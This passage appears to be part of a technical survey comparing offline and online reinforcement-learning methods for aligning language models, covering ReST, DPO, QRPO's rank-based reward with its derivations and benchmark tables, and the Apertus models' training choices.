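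Gulcehre and colleagues give several reasons. Offline Q-learning faces the same difficulty as in StarCraft because there are 32,000 tokens to choose from at each step. The reward arrives only once the sentence is complete, so the method must determine which tokens contributed to it. Value learning is also sensitive to its settings, and sampling from the policy covers only a small part of its possible outputs.

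Offline RL losses also have less room to improve on BC because text generation is deterministic. In a game of chance, a value function helps by averaging over lucky and unlucky outcomes, but a given translation always gets the same score, so the filter can use that score directly. A value function is then only needed to divide the credit among the tokens.

Gulcehre and Cevher put it more strongly in the lecture where they call offline RL losses "not necessary", saying that learning a value function that generalises well for language is "incredibly hard". To the paper's reasons they add the "deadly triad", the standard name for combining a neural network, off-policy data and bootstrapping, which can make the values diverge.

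On the training sets, the team's state-value functions ranked outputs almost exactly as the reward model did, with a rank correlation above 99%, so the difficulty was not in fitting the data. The team argued that these functions did not need to generalise because all the training was offline. The lecture's emphasis on generalisation suggests a different view by 2025, though the slide does not connect it to these figures.

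Later papers mostly report similar trouble with Q-learning. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also attributes the minor role of value-based methods in RLHF to the huge action space. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), on offline training of code models, avoids Q-learning because earlier researchers had found that deriving a policy from learned values made language models unstable. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) confirms that a naive Q-learning update is ineffective on a language model, but derives a modified loss that learns token by token from off-policy data and works on standard benchmarks. The 2023 failures may therefore be due more to the versions of Q-learning available then than to value functions in general.

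ReST's human evaluation also complicates the lecture's verdict. B-VMPO earned a lower reward than BC, but human raters scored it highly. Gulcehre and colleagues credit its value function and KL penalty with preventing overfitting to the reward model, and they say that BC can overfit. So offline RL losses were unnecessary for raising the reward, but one of them may have helped produce translations that people rated highly.

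A simpler explanation for B-VMPO's success is that it did not push the reward as far. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in PPO had much the same effect as stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warned that this could depend on the settings. The weight of B-VMPO's penalty also fell from 1 to 0.00001 during training. Adding the same penalty to BC, or stopping BC at the same reward, would have helped show whether the value function contributed anything, but the ReST paper reports neither test.

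## Later tests, QRPO and Apertus, 2023 to 2026

ReST beat PPO in one comparison on a small translation model, so the wider case for training in batches depends on what other teams found. Most of them report that a model learns more from its own recent outputs than from a dataset fixed in advance, though the outputs need not be very recent. Gulcehre's lab has moved from filtering to Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), a 2025 method that learns from poor outputs as well as good ones.

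### Filtered self-training in other hands

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested ReST-EM, a close relative of ReST, on competition mathematics and programming. Their models generated many solutions to each problem, a program kept those that reached the right answer or passed the tests, and the models trained on these. This worked better than training on human-written solutions. But on the programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round and later rounds lowered performance, much as human ratings of ReST's translations peaked after one Grow step. This happened even though ReST-EM restarts from the original model each round, whereas ReST continues from the latest policy.

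In their 2025 slides, Gulcehre and Cevher say that Llama 3.1 uses ReST, which is right about the general approach but imprecise about the name. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes six rounds of training. In each round, the latest model typically generates 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and a reward model picks the best. Meta trains the model on the picked answers, then applies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. Taking the single best answer to each prompt is closer to RAFT than to ReST, and Meta does not describe ReST's reuse of a batch under rising thresholds. Meta's team also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. This supports the argument that offline methods save compute, at a much larger scale than the ReST experiments.

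### How fresh the samples need to be

Llama 3's procedure resamples between rounds. Training that never resamples has done worse in most direct comparisons. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting model and found that online training produced better outputs. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained the gap on its own, and using larger models did not close it. The offline policies were better at telling which of two outputs was preferable, but worse at writing good ones.

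*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for two loss functions at two model sizes. With a 70-billion-parameter model, online training reached a win rate of 85.5% on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, compared with 81.0% for offline training. But the paper adds that a team with only human preference data must train a reward model before it can train online, and that a poor reward model can cancel the advantage.

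Neither result counts against growing-batch RL, which does resample. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested settings between fully offline and fully online training by varying how often the model that generates samples is updated to match the one being trained. Fully offline DPO did clearly worst. Updating the generator as rarely as once every 100 training steps did about as well as keeping it current, on both mathematics and instruction following. This is the best evidence so far for the central idea of ReST, that training can continue for a while between batches. However, ReST used 500,000 updates per Improve step, and nobody has shown that the result holds for that many.

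Online RL has become simpler since 2023. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value network. Donato and colleagues had made much the same correction to PPO for translation. Methods of this kind are now routine for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) note that most of the 18 models they compared with their own had gone through extra RL.

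Online training can also work with somewhat stale samples. In the GRPO experiments in *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) ran sampling alongside training, and an output could come from a policy up to two versions old. The practical choice in 2026 is therefore more about how long to wait before sampling again than about whether to train online or offline.

Gulcehre's lab studied PPO's collapses in *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024), using Atari games and simulated robots but no language models. The policy network's internal representations became less varied as training went on, until PPO's limit on policy changes stopped working and performance collapsed.

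### Why DPO needs pairs

Alignment methods usually try to raise the reward while keeping the policy close to a reference model, normally the supervised model that training starts from. If a weight β sets the penalty on KL divergence from the reference, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals the average of exp(R/β) over everything the reference model might write in reply to x. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

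R(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

If Z were known, alignment would reduce to regression. Every stored output would have a target probability, and training would move the policy towards it. But a language model can write far too many replies for anyone to compute Z by summing over them. DPO avoids the problem by subtracting the equation for one output from the equation for another. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also explains. DPO therefore always needs two outputs to the same prompt.

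*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) argues that preference pairs discard information about how good each answer is. Suppose two answers score 0.95 and 0.90, both better than what the model usually writes. DPO uses only the fact that the first beat the second, and makes the second less likely. It can also widen the gap between them by making both less likely, which shifts probability to outputs that are not in the dataset. This resembles the offline RL problem of actions missing from the data.

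Estimating Z from samples does not work either, because the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, very high rewards, which a sample will probably miss. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

### Replacing the reward with a rank

QRPO changes the reward so that Z becomes easy to calculate. It scores an output by its rank among the reference model's outputs to the same prompt:

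R_q(x, y) = the share of reference outputs that score no higher than y.

An output at the 90th percentile gets 0.9. If ties are rare, the reference model's own outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on this scale, whatever the original rewards looked like. The average of exp(R_q/β) is then a simple integral,

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1),

and it is the same for every prompt. The loss is the squared error in the rearranged equation:

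L = E[(R_q(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)))²].

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,202. Dividing exp(10t) by this gives the target for an output of rank t.

| Rank among reference outputs | exp(10t) | Target probability, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (best) | 22,026 | 10 times |
| 0.9 | 8,103 | 3.7 times |
| 0.77 | 2,208 | about the same |
| 0.5 (median) | 148 | 0.07 times |
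| 0 (worst) | 1 | 0.0005 times |

The model learns nothing from the outputs that ReST's filter rejects. QRPO addresses this by giving even poor outputs a fixed target, so the policy can learn to make a median output about 15 times less likely without pushing its probability towards zero.

The target policy also stays closer to the reference policy than a hard cut-off would. At β = 0.1 its KL divergence is about 1.3, compared with 2.3 for perfect imitation of the top 10% of samples, yet its outputs have an average rank of 0.90 on the old scale, against 0.95 for the cut-off. Matrenok and colleagues describe the target as roughly what best-of-n sampling would produce with n = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here.

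Ranking also has drawbacks. If every answer the reference model gives is bad, the least bad still ranks near 1. Rank also doesn't measure how much better the best answer is than the others. And a translation that scores well because it repeats a sentence will also rank well. QRPO limits how strongly the policy can favour such an output but does not detect it.

The developer samples between 1 and 20 reference outputs per prompt, scores them, and stores the scores before training starts. Training can then run entirely offline, on those same outputs or on others. With a single reference output, the estimated rank is 1 if the training output scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. This estimate is very noisy for any one example but correct on average.

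### QRPO's results

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, using two starting models and two chat datasets, and chose the best version of each on held-out data. Besides DPO, they tested REBEL, which learns from the difference between two rewards, and SimPO, a DPO variant that corrects for length. The chat figures below are length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, and the last row shows the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

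| Test | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback data | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback data | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO did best with Llama. With Mistral, it was barely ahead on one dataset and tied on the other, and without the length adjustment, DPO beat it on both (49.8% to 46.6%, and 39.0% to 36.7%).

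Matrenok and colleagues also claim that QRPO has less length bias, the tendency to treat longer answers as better. In the Llama model trained on Magpie-Air, the rewards implied by the policy rose with length under DPO and SimPO but not under QRPO or REBEL. But on UltraFeedback, QRPO's raw win rate with Llama was 65.6%, almost 16 points above its adjusted win rate. A gap that large usually means the answers were long, so a policy may show little length bias in its implied rewards and still write long answers.

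The LeetCode test matters most for the argument about ReST. The starting model passed 20.9% of tests, and supervised training on correct answers lowered that to 18.8%. This training was the closest method in the experiment to ReST's Improve step, and the only one that did worse than no further training. ReST differs in that it raises its threshold in stages and draws new batches, and ReST-EM had improved much larger models on programming by similar means. But the result weakens the view in the 2025 slides that plain imitation is enough, since every method that also used worse answers did better.

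All of these rivals can run offline. Matrenok and colleagues did not compare QRPO with PPO or GRPO, even on LeetCode, where a test-based reward makes online RL the obvious alternative. Their experiments therefore show that QRPO is a good choice for someone who has already decided to train offline, but not how much quality is lost by training offline instead of online.

### The model's own samples or someone else's

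Stored data can come from the reference model or from outside sources, such as people or a stronger model. Matrenok and colleagues compared the two for Llama on Magpie-Air, whose answers come from a stronger model than the one being trained.

At β = 0.1, the reference model's own samples gave better results than the outside answers, even with few reference scores per prompt, and more scores increased the advantage. At β = 0.003, the outside answers gave the best result overall, and the model's own samples needed many reference scores to come close.

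The formula for the target policy helps to explain the reversal. At β = 0.1, an output becomes more likely if it ranks above about the 77th percentile, and a handful of samples will usually include one that does. At β = 0.003, the threshold is above the 98th percentile, so most small batches contain no output to reinforce. A stronger model can supply answers that rank this high. These answers also rank so far above most of the reference model's outputs that one to three reference scores are enough to show that they are good. Extra scores help to separate outputs in the middle of the range, where many score close together.

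The quality of the outside data also matters. UltraFeedback's answers are worse than Magpie-Air's, and most of the methods did best on UltraFeedback when the model's own samples replaced those answers.

Matrenok and colleagues consider the larger β more realistic. They write that research papers often report their best scores from weak regularisation and outside data, but that this would be unstable in a large training pipeline with many tasks. They say QRPO would fit a procedure like Llama 3's, which used several rounds of DPO at β = 0.1 with new samples each time. Each round could also add its reference outputs to a growing training set. This is again growing-batch RL, with regression in place of filtered imitation.

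### Apertus

Apertus is a family of fully open language models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, came out in September 2025, and Gulcehre, Matrenok and Moalla are among their many authors. Hernández-Cano and colleagues aligned both models with QRPO after supervised training. They generated ten reference outputs per prompt, used these to estimate ranks, included them as training examples, and added answers from other language models. The scores came from a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

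According to *Apertus* (2025), the project's first technical report, Gulcehre's method, QRPO, did about as well as DPO on the 8B model and better on the 70B model. The team therefore chose QRPO, in a version that divides β by the length of the answer. This is the only comparison of the two methods at that scale.

Later versions of Apertus went back to DPO. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) used a simplified form of it for small Apertus models in *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues used online RL with checkable rewards, followed by DPO. Matrenok contributed to that version, but Gulcehre is not on its list of contributors, so the change is not evidence about his views.

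Xu and colleagues' tests allow a rough comparison of DPO with the earlier QRPO model. Their best offline DPO run started from the supervised 8B model of version 1.0 and raised its average across 16 benchmarks from 47.8 to 53.4. The released model, which had been aligned with QRPO, averaged 51.0. It was better than the DPO model at following instructions (68.4 against 64.1 on the IFEval benchmark) but much worse at chat. The comparison doesn't establish which algorithm is better, because the DPO run was the best of many on these same benchmarks and the two models were aligned on different data.

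The tests provide more evidence about online and offline training. Xu and colleagues trained one supervised 8B model further in different ways and measured how well each resulting version followed instructions.

| Further training | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Online RL with checkable rewards | 85.8 | 83.0 |
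| Online RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Offline DPO had far less effect than either online method. But the two kinds of DPO differed in their judges and in the source of their answers, as well as in when the answers were sampled. The offline answers came from 24 other models, while the online answers came from the model in training.

A programming error separated these factors by accident, because one set of runs meant to be online took all its samples from the initial model instead of the current one. The best of these runs improved the average by 4.4 points, against 3.7 for offline DPO on the other models' answers. In a later comparison from a different checkpoint, with more benchmarks, online DPO led by a similar 0.6 points. At least some of the advantage of online training therefore seems to come from training the model on its own outputs, which can be generated in advance and stored.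 These are single runs with small differences, so the evidence is only suggestive.

On the 70B model, the order reversed. Applied after online RL, offline DPO averaged 56.1 and online DPO 55.5. Online RL had shortened the model's answers to about 250 tokens. Online DPO shortened them further, to 231, while offline DPO doubled them to 501 and greatly improved chat scores. Once a model has stopped writing long answers, online training has few of them to reward, but outside data can bring them back. However, 10.6% of the offline model's outputs were degenerate, compared with 2.2% for online DPO, and it followed instructions less well. Xu and colleagues ended up using offline DPO followed by online DPO.

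Their hardware figures bear on Gulcehre's original argument about compute. Online DPO for the 70B model ran on 144 nodes for under 12 hours, while the offline stage trained on 16 nodes. But the offline stage also needed a dataset, built from 6.2 million answers that 24 models generated and a 235-billion-parameter judge scored. That extra computation is worthwhile only if the data is used in more than one training run.
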